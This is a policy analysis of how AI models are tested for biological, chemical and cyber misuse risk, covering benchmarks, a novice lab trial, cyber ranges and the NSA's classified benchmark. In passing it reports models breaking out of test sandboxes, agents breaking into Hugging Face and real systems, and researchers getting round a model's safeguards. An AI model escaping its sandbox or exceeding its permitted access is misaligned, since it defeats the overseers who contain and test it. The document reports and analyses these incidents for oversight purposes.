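Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that biological threats, unlike nuclear ones, start from things that are common in nature and can be copied with ordinary laboratory equipment. They consider practical skill one of the main barriers for a novice. Many working biologists have that skill and can recognise good advice about it, so testers can do a lot without the government. Much of chemistry is also available outside government, in textbooks, although governments restrict trade in some of the ingredients for weapons.

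Testers also need to know who might attack and how. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the Washington think tank CSIS says that people testing for a dangerous capability should state which harm they are worried about, who might cause it and what tools that person already has. They should then identify the bottleneck that the model removes, and how much faster, more reliable or easier to hide the attempt becomes.

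Published science is little help in judging who might attack or where they would get stuck. A retired weapons scientist might know that a step described in one line of a textbook delayed a well-funded programme for a year. An intelligence officer might know that a particular group has money but nobody who can run a laboratory.

Some of this history is public, however. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons before it attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, and researchers have published detailed studies of what went wrong.

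AI companies also spot some suspicious users themselves. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a virus more harmful, though such research can also lead to better vaccines. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, which made Anthropic more suspicious. An intelligence agency might have known what that institute really does.

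Testers without clearances mostly use three methods, and secret knowledge could help with each in a different way:

| Open method | What it leaves unmeasured | What secret knowledge could add |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Whether a person could act on the answers | Questions on subjects too sensitive to publish |
| Graded plans | Whether the plan would work in practice | Graders who know where past programmes failed |
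| Laboratory trials with safe tasks | The dangerous work itself, and the effort of getting materials and equipment | A more realistic picture of the attacker, and so a better choice of task |

### Written questions

WMDP-Chem is a public benchmark of 408 four-option multiple-choice questions about chemistry. Specialists wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover background knowledge that someone might misuse, but leave out anything the writers thought too sensitive to release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the benchmark, warns that a higher score doesn't establish that a model is more useful to someone misusing chemistry.

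Comparing models with human experts doesn't solve this problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives an expert score of 43.3% on the chemistry questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An expert in one branch of chemistry may know little about another, so a model can beat the experts through breadth alone. The same report sets an expert-level threshold for spotting errors in biological procedures, and most of the models it covers passed. But the testers had no trials with human users and no access to more hazardous private question sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, so they had to use benchmark scores as a stand-in for real uplift. The virology test is private but not classified, so they would have needed its owners' permission to use it, not a security clearance.

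DualChem, the private benchmark from Scale and CAISSI, is the clearest public example of a government institute helping to make such a test. They announced their partnership in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. FedScoop reported that experts put together the 600 questions and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them, but it did not say whether any of these people worked for the government. The questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis methods. They describe realistic work that could have a good or bad purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

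Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically got about half the answers right, and the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, chance could move that top score by about four percentage points either way. FedScoop gave no score for human chemists, so it is hard to say how worrying 67% is.

The results on the models' judgement are easier to interpret. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious the dangers were, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The testers could collect this useful evidence about safeguards without knowing any secrets.

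In 2024 the American institute also looked outside government, publicly asking for ways to assess the dual-use abilities of chemical and biological AI models. One reply, *NIST AISI RFI* (2024), came from EBRC, a group that includes leading American engineering biologists.

A model's help can greatly improve people's results on paper, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, found much less benefit in laboratory work. The review cites a study in which novices with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks than those with only the internet. Graded plans for acquiring a weapon, like the ones Deloitte marked for Anthropic, also measure what people can do on paper.

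### The trial of 153 novices

Most of the evidence on laboratory work comes from one experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report an eight-week trial with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 and had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

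Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the participants worked with a harmless virus. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models gave no detectable advantage, but a comparison based on nine successes is very weak. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 40% of the group with models and 19% of the other group would succeed. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

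Some of the other results slightly favoured the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of those steps.

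Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an extra analysis after the trial. They estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect or even lowered the chance of success. They put the probability that the models helped at least a little at about 86%.

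The participants' records suggest why the benefit was small. Models gave clear instructions for growing cells but often got details wrong when participants had to assemble pieces of DNA. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

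### What the trial says about later models

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not quickly turn beginners into competent virologists, but it can't show what later models can do. The newest models available, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out more than halfway through the trial, and developers have since replaced both. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They expect people to get better at using models and note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer of the errors that held participants back. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, calls the study a "snapshot" and a baseline for future comparisons.

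The result also applies only to novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with some university training in biology may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could attempt some tasks without finishing earlier ones. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials and equipment and complete every step in order.

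The researchers describe no use of classified information, but their advisory board included experts in national security, virology and biosecurity. The board advised on the trial's design and approved publication, so the trial benefited from some security expertise while remaining open to criticism from other scientists.

### OpenAI and Los Alamos

When OpenAI (2024) announced its partnership with Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, it said that written tests had been informative but did not fully capture the skills of laboratory work. It planned to have experts and novices carry out safe tasks with GPT-4o, which could respond to speech and images. The tasks would stand in for more dangerous ones.

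The study Los Alamos published in December 2025 was more modest. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work and asked them to make ordinary bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the o1 group and one in the other group completed the task. If the model had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

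The researchers had first tried a version with voice and video, but volunteers found it distracting, and it told them to press red buttons that their machines didn't have. The researchers concluded that trials like this should record in detail where people get stuck instead of aiming for statistical significance. That is sensible for a study of ten people, but less so in general. The Boston trial was also too small to answer its main question, but it gave a rough upper limit on the average benefit, which policymakers need.

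According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), OpenAI provided the models and explained how they worked, while the laboratory contributed technical expertise, designed the experiment and paid for it from its own research programme. Neither the laboratory nor the researchers mention classified information. A university with a biology department could probably have run the same study.

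The researchers' advice does suggest a role for secret knowledge. They want testers to begin with a threat model, which describes the attacker's aims, skills and resources, and then choose a safe task that represents what this attacker would have to do. An uncleared biologist can design the task, but an intelligence agency may be better at describing the attacker.

### Government tests of new models

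CAISI, the American institute, has taken part in biological tests of at least two Claude models. The biological results in Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both include a section on red teaming with CAISI. The headings refer to "ASL-4", a higher level of risk in the company's safety policy at the time.

Dstl's part in British testing is even less visible, since ministers have not said what it contributed to the test of any particular model. UK AISI tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The institute was therefore getting early access to Anthropic's newest models again, two months after it had missed Mythos 5.1. But the article mentions this test in connection with unsafe behaviour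 by the model, so it is not evidence that Dstl or anyone else checked the model for weapons risk.

### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic publishes its decisions about chemical and biological risk, which it divides into two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of novel weapons.

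A trial with novices is relevant to CB-1 but provides almost no evidence about CB-2, where the comparison is with some of the best scientists in the field. For CB-2, Anthropic looks for weaknesses that would stop a model from doing such an expert's work.

In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of its summary. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model below CB-2 can still be of real use to a weapons programme.

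In September Anthropic reached the same decision about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later it put Claude Opus 5.5 at the same level. The new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in these tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for the earlier model. The decisions may not be strictly comparable, though, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among recent policy changes.

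The CB-1 rating and the results of the Boston trial can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Anthropic was judging models from a year later, and someone with a basic technical background may know more than most of the trial's participants. A company may also treat a model as dangerous before a trial has shown that it is.

Anthropic used human-run and automated tests for its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, the newest automated test known to the reviewers dated from May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. New models can quickly become too capable for old tests, and a test that every recent model passes can't show which of them has crossed the CB-2 threshold.

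In its summaries of the two September reports, Anthropic cites outside testing of the models' ability to do AI research, but none of their ability to help with weapons. It presents the weapons decision there as its own judgement. The summaries are short, so an agency may have taken part without being mentioned.

The decision affects ordinary scientists. Fable, the version of the model for general use, blocks most biology research tasks and gives the user an answer from the older Opus 5 instead. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Organisations can also apply for access to the less restricted Mythos. Secret knowledge might be useful even if it never changed a CB rating. If an agency knew which few steps stop attackers, it could help Anthropic restrict information about those steps and block fewer harmless questions.

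### Has classified knowledge changed a decision?

CAISI's test of Opus 4.6 comes closest to a public example of secret expertise adding to this testing, but Anthropic did not publish the findings. It also did not say whether the testers used classified information or whether it would have decided differently without the test. The government's choice of chemistry for DualChem is even weaker evidence. Officials may have had a secret reason for it, but Scale's policy head said only that the company had asked which national-security field to start with.

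Agencies may keep serious findings secret, so this lack of evidence does not prove that classified knowledge has made no difference. But the public record would look the same if the agencies had added nothing to what the company's own biologists already knew. A developer could help settle the matter by writing down its decision before a government test and later saying whether the result changed it, without revealing anything about the weapon or the reason.

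## What does secret expertise add to cyber testing, and why does the NSA now set the threshold?

Hacking is the easiest of these dangers to test without secrets, because testers can build a practice network, let a model attack it and see whether the attack works. Secret knowledge is more useful for judging what success on a practice network would mean for a real one. Even so, the American government's most formal secret test is for hacking. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified benchmark for hacking ability and put the Director of the NSA in charge of the threshold. Officials finished the rules in August but kept them private, and no model is publicly known to have crossed the threshold.

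### An attack works or it fails

Testers can safely try out a hacker's methods on computers they own, whereas nobody can check a bomb design by setting off the bomb. They can use a cyber range, which is an imitation of an organisation's network with servers, user accounts and weak points but no real data. The model gets a starting point and a goal, such as stealing a file from a particular machine. To reach the goal, it may have to find other computers, collect passwords and move from machine to machine. Testers often hide a random string of characters on the target. If the model reports the string, they know it got in and don't need an expert to judge whether its account is convincing.

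UK AISI has a 32-step cyber range that it estimates would take a person 20 hours to complete. Three models had completed it by May 2026. The table shows 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

| Model | Month of result | Attempts completed | Range of plausible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| A newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
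| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

Even one success proves that a model can do the whole attack, but ten attempts are too few to rank the models. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance.

On long ranges, small differences in reliability also produce large differences in score. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of steps would finish 30% of its attempts, while one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish 60%. This is one reason results can jump between versions.

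An attacker can also try again. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, as long as nobody notices the failed attempts.

None of this requires a security clearance. A civilian institute can build the network, run the attack and publish the score, as UK AISI did within days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. Testers do need a well-sealed network, since models have broken out of badly configured tests and attacked real organisations. In October NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance for anyone who trains or tests AI agents. It recommends single-use machines and connections only to approved addresses, and advises testers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

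### What a practice network leaves out

The 32-step range has no active defenders. In a real company, software and security staff watch for intruders, so a clumsy attack that works on the range might set off an alarm there in minutes.

Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack in 60% of its attempts when nobody is watching. If each step has the same chance, d, of alerting someone who then shuts the attack down, the chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is (1 − d)³².

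| Chance of detection at each step | Chance of 32 steps unnoticed | Chance of a completed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

These detection rates are invented, and real rates would vary by step, since scanning a whole network is much easier to detect than logging in with a stolen password. But they show how much the threat depends on the detection rate, which an unguarded range can't measure. A model that seriously threatens a small hospital could be little more than a nuisance to a large bank.

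Ranges also differ from real networks. Builders normally make sure a range can be solved, whereas a real network might have no usable way in. A real network might also contain forgotten equipment that nobody would think to simulate. Tests on a range built from known weaknesses can underestimate a model that finds new ones. The latest models can find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

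### What an intelligence agency could add

The NSA should have better numbers for that table than a civilian tester. Its staff both attack and defend networks, so they know something about how often intruders get caught and what gives them away. With this knowledge, the agency could add realistic defenders to a range or copy the methods of a particular foreign group. It could also compare a model with its own hackers. That would help assess uplift, since a model that turns a petty criminal into a competent hacker may be no help to a hostile state.

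The agency can also test models on real systems that no civilian institute could legally probe. DiMolfetta reports that officials told The New York Times the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks. The officials said the agency was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

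Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in June that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". If true, this would be the best example so far of a finding that only a security agency could produce. But the remark is second-hand, and no agency has publicly confirmed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. It is also hard to interpret without knowing which systems Warner meant, or whether the model started outside them or with an ordinary user's access.

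Better evidence comes from a December 2026 joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. American AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

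Here the NSA was well placed to judge the practical consequences of a model's work, because making and breaking codes is its oldest job. The agencies didn't name the affected systems, so outside cryptographers can't check the conclusion. They might also have reached it themselves if they had seen the discoveries.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to do two things, with the NSA acting for Defense and CISA for Homeland Security.

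The first was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. That phrase is slightly ambiguous because the sentence before it mentions setting the threshold but not ruling on a particular model. Most commentators take it to cover both. The departments must share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

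The second task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The 30 days therefore end when the model is released to those partners, although some news reports describe them as the last 30 days before public release. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model.

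The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Three days later, Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum that had ordered nuclear, chemical and biological testing. That left cyber as the only one of these fields with a publicly known presidential instruction to run classified tests of how a model could be misused.

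The White House did not explain in the order why it chose the NSA, but the agency was an obvious candidate. President Biden had already given it the classified cyber tests in 2024, and it has secure computers, cleared staff and knowledge of real attacks. Also, only people with the right clearance could handle a benchmark that used unpatched flaws or details of foreign networks. The order lists NIST, the civilian institute's parent, among the bodies to be consulted on the scheme's design, but not among those the NSA's director must consult on the determination.

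Trump had rejected an earlier version in May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. That version gave the government 90 days with a model. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to it, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense.

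### Two interventions in June

The government restricted two companies' models before it had finished either the benchmark or the framework.

The first case was the export-control order of 12 June against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to shut off both models for everyone. The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made the model do cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the government had turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us".

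The Commerce Department gave the order in an unpublished letter, reportedly under the Export Control Reform Act and rules on military-intelligence uses of American technology. A second letter on 26 June restored access for some trusted partners, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, after 18 or 19 days offline (accounts differ), while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

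Anthropic said that other available models could do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do, and that defenders routinely did such things. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and an executive at an AI security company, said that almost nobody in the industry believed there was "any factual basis for this action", according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

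The government never disclosed a specific threat. It may have had classified evidence that made the researchers' finding much more alarming than it looked, or it may have overreacted to something most specialists would have called ordinary. The reported trigger came from a private company, not a secret test.

Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. About 20 customers got access at first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving them "customer by customer", according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). Gold's source said OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But it admitted there could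 be unforeseen risks, especially if someone combined the model with other tools.

Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch in early July.

The two cases had different legal bases, since Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department and OpenAI agreed to a request from the White House. Gold found AI companies confused about which agency was in charge. Neither case shows how the NSA's threshold works in practice, because officials had until 1 August to set it.

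### The framework of August 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many people had expected to read the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily circulate a document widely just because it was unclassified.

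Officials presented the final version to companies the next day. Those who attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). They were not allowed to scan or photograph the document, so they have since had to rely largely on memory.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but said the framework did not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices would take part in the review. Their involvement is compatible with the order if the NSA decides whether a model is covered and the other offices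 then help to examine it.

Officials also encouraged companies to hand over versions close to the one they planned to release. That makes the results more relevant, because an early version may lack abilities or safeguards that the released model will have. But it leaves the developer less time to fix whatever the testers find.

By September several practical questions were still open, including how a company should approach the government and who would examine its model. One person told Axios for a second *Scoop* (2026) that the definition amounted to the government telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. The classified threshold may be more precise, but a company that hasn't seen it can't plan around it. Officials also hadn't included a process for reporting incidents publicly, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging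 Face that summer.

The framework does not apply to open-weight models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. That spares smaller developers and researchers a burden, but a developer can't take back an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. According to the National Law Review, CAISI judged in July that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. If that gap persists, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills could be free to download about six months after a closed model crosses the NSA's threshold.

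### Has the NSA designated a model?

As of early December 2026, there is no public example. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. He did not say whether any of them had supplied an unreleased model, and DiMolfetta notes that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running.

OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber risk under the company's own published policy. The government's similar-sounding label is separate, and the NSA assigns it using a classified benchmark. Astra seems a likely candidate for that label, and the NSA may well have designated it, but nobody has said so publicly.

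During the autumn dispute over British access, an unnamed official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received any new frontier model. This is the best sign that some kind of review was operating, and it suggests that early review was a general practice. It doesn't show whether the NSA had scored the models or whether any had passed the threshold.

The order does not require the NSA to announce a designation, and even the developer need only be told about the assessment "as appropriate". The public silence therefore doesn't show whether the NSA has designated every leading model since August or has never used the threshold.

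### One agency sets the standard and applies it

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out on the day of the signing that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but can't refuse the label. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying that the NSA applies the label through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order offers no appeal, and its final section says that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer who thought the NSA had made a mistake would have to persuade the agency itself.

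This is a problem because benchmarks often contain mistakes. A badly built task may reject a correct solution, or let a model pass by using a shortcut that would never work on a real network. When testers publish a benchmark, outsiders find these faults and complain. If the same agency writes the benchmark, runs it and makes the decision, someone inside the agency has to catch them.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes adding a separate assessor. She suggests federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These are private organisations that do long-term research for the government. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from AI developers because their government agreements restrict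 outside work. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services the government wants to use. Liu accepts that this would take extra time and money, but thinks both are manageable.

Her proposal addresses concerns about errors better than concerns about independence. The centres she names have no stake in whether a model gets the label, and their experts could check a classified benchmark without revealing it. But they depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to tell the agency that its test is wrong. An assessor chosen by another department or by Congress would be more independent, but might take longer to set up.

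There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If the NSA built a task around an unpatched flaw, publishing the task would reveal the flaw to any criminal who read it. A developer who knew the exact questions could also train a model to fail them. The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have for decades published limits on features such as encryption strength while the government kept its assessment methods secret. But a limit on hacking ability would be harder to specify than the length of an encryption key, and it would go out of date faster.

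Some critics worry more about the NSA director's discretion than about the secrecy. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" but said that giving the director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", according to PBS.

### Is the scheme really voluntary?

On paper, participation is voluntary. The order rules out a mandatory licence, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress. It predicts that courts would quickly stop an attempt.

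Critics reply that a company may feel unable to refuse even if the law lets it. Adam Conner makes this argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He notes that the government took Anthropic's models away from the public, that OpenAI agreed to a limited release two weeks later, and that officials then gave OpenAI permission for a full release. Conner concludes that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. He raised further questions about the framework in Lawfare in October 2026, in *The Many Open Questions*.

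Conner's think tank is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. Its writer had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

The argument depends on whether the government punishes companies that refuse. The evidence of pressure is strong. OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request and did not want this process to become the norm. It had also just seen a rival lose its newest products because of a letter. The "begging them for hours" remark suggests that officials had asked Anthropic for something unspecified and not got it.

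The evidence for a permanent licence is weaker. The order against Anthropic followed a reported failure of safeguards in a released model, not a refusal to submit one for review. Both June cases also happened while officials had no framework to follow, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks. No public case shows what happens when a developer declines the 30-day review and releases a powerful model anyway, so it isn't possible to know whether the scheme has become a licence.

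If the scheme really is voluntary, developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers do so, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require developers to give the NSA a covered model before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations. They could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

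Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the clearances to replace the government. His argument is reasonable for cyber tests that use secret information. But his bill would also extend the reviews to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which the NSA knows much less about. The agency would need help from the Energy Department and others, the kind of help the TRAINS Taskforce was meant to provide.

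### The NSA also needs software flaws

When the NSA learns of a flaw in a popular program that the manufacturer doesn't know about, it can tell the manufacturer, which makes users safer, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. The danger of keeping quiet became clear in 2017, when someone leaked a hacking tool widely attributed to the agency. The WannaCry attack used the tool to spread around the world that May and disrupted hospitals across England.

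A model that finds thousands of flaws makes this conflict of interest much larger. The NSA may see new flaws before the companies that could fix them, and may want to keep some for its own hackers. Speaking about AI in general, Kosiba said of the access he wanted, "We're going to take advantage of that." He added that people would always check that the agency's use of models complied with the law, but the law allows a great deal of foreign spying.

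As a safeguard, the order makes access for review subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, which could forbid the NSA from using a borrowed model for its own operations. The details belong in the framework, which the government won't publish, so outsiders don't know whether it contains such a ban. A company that reads the rules in a meeting and can't keep a copy will also find it hard to check later whether the agency has followed them.

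Taking the job away from the NSA would also have a drawback. Many of the people who know most about attacking networks learned by doing it for a living, and a tester who had never broken into a defended system would be guessing at the detection rates. Involving CISA is a better remedy, since its job is to defend. The order requires the NSA's director to consult CISA about the determination, though the director can ignore its advice.

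Storing unreleased models with the government also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that a collection of model details and threat data would attract hostile hackers. If Warner's account of the model breaking into classified government systems is even partly right, some of those systems might not be safe places to store a copy of it.

### Thirty days to patch

The strongest practical argument for early review is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Mythos in April, delaying a public release and giving a preview to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence so they could find and fix flaws first. The order is meant to make such arrangements routine. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, with the AI industry and operators of essential services, to confirm newly found vulnerabilities and coordinate patches.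 It also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

This argument holds even if the secret benchmark isn't very accurate. If the NSA mistakenly labels a harmless model, a developer that chose to take part faces a short delay. If it misses a dangerous one, defenders lose the warning. A low threshold would therefore make sense, although it would also bring in more models and leave fewer staff to examine each one.

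Thirty days may not be enough, however. Using a model to find a flaw can take minutes, but the manufacturer has to write and test a patch, and thousands of organisations then have to install it. A small water company may take months, and some old industrial equipment never gets patched. The rejected draft's 90 days would have helped more organisations but slowed releases. The head start also ends early if a rival developer outside the scheme, or one with an open-weight model, reaches the same level. On UK AISI's range, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's April score about a month later.

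## Did secret expertise make these the easiest risks to test credibly?

Secret expertise made it possible to test AI models properly for nuclear weapons risks, but it doesn't explain why hacking and biology risks were easier to test than others. The first joint American and British tests, in late 2024, relied mainly on public benchmarks and private tasks that needed no clearance. The British institute also tested whether models could act on their own, a subject on which no security agency had secret expertise.

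### What makes a test credible

A credible test has to measure the real danger, and someone has to know the right answers. The tester must have no stake in the result, and the people who decide what to do about the model have to believe the result.

A test can meet some of these standards and fail others. A written driving exam has correct answers and an impartial examiner, and the authorities trust it, but someone who can't steer a car can still pass.

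A test is useless if nobody believes it, but being believed doesn't make it accurate. Whether people believe a test depends on who they are as well as on the test itself. Officials may believe a poor test because a respected agency ran it, or ignore a good one from an organisation they have never heard of.

Secret expertise can help testers measure the real danger and find the right answers, and it may reassure officials. It does little to make the testing independent, because an agency that holds the secrets may also want to use the model.

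### The argument and its weak points

The argument that secret expertise made these risks the easiest to test has four premises:

1. A credible test needs an authority on what counts as dangerous help.
2. State agencies are that authority for nuclear, radiological, biological and cyber threats.
3. The partnerships gave AI institutes access to the agencies' knowledge.
4. No agency had comparable knowledge of other risks, such as a model escaping human control.

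Testers need an authority only when they can't safely try the dangerous thing themselves. They can't safely test a bomb, but they can attack a practice network, and they can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation with a chatbot.

State agencies are the authority on warheads, and they know more than outsiders about state hackers and the security of radioactive material. But in biology, most of the people who can judge a model's answers work outside government.

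It is hard to check how much of this knowledge reached the institutes. The best-documented use of secret knowledge in testing is the NNSA's questioning of Claude, which began in April 2024 under an arrangement with Anthropic. That was seven months before the TRAINS Taskforce existed, so the work didn't depend on the taskforce.

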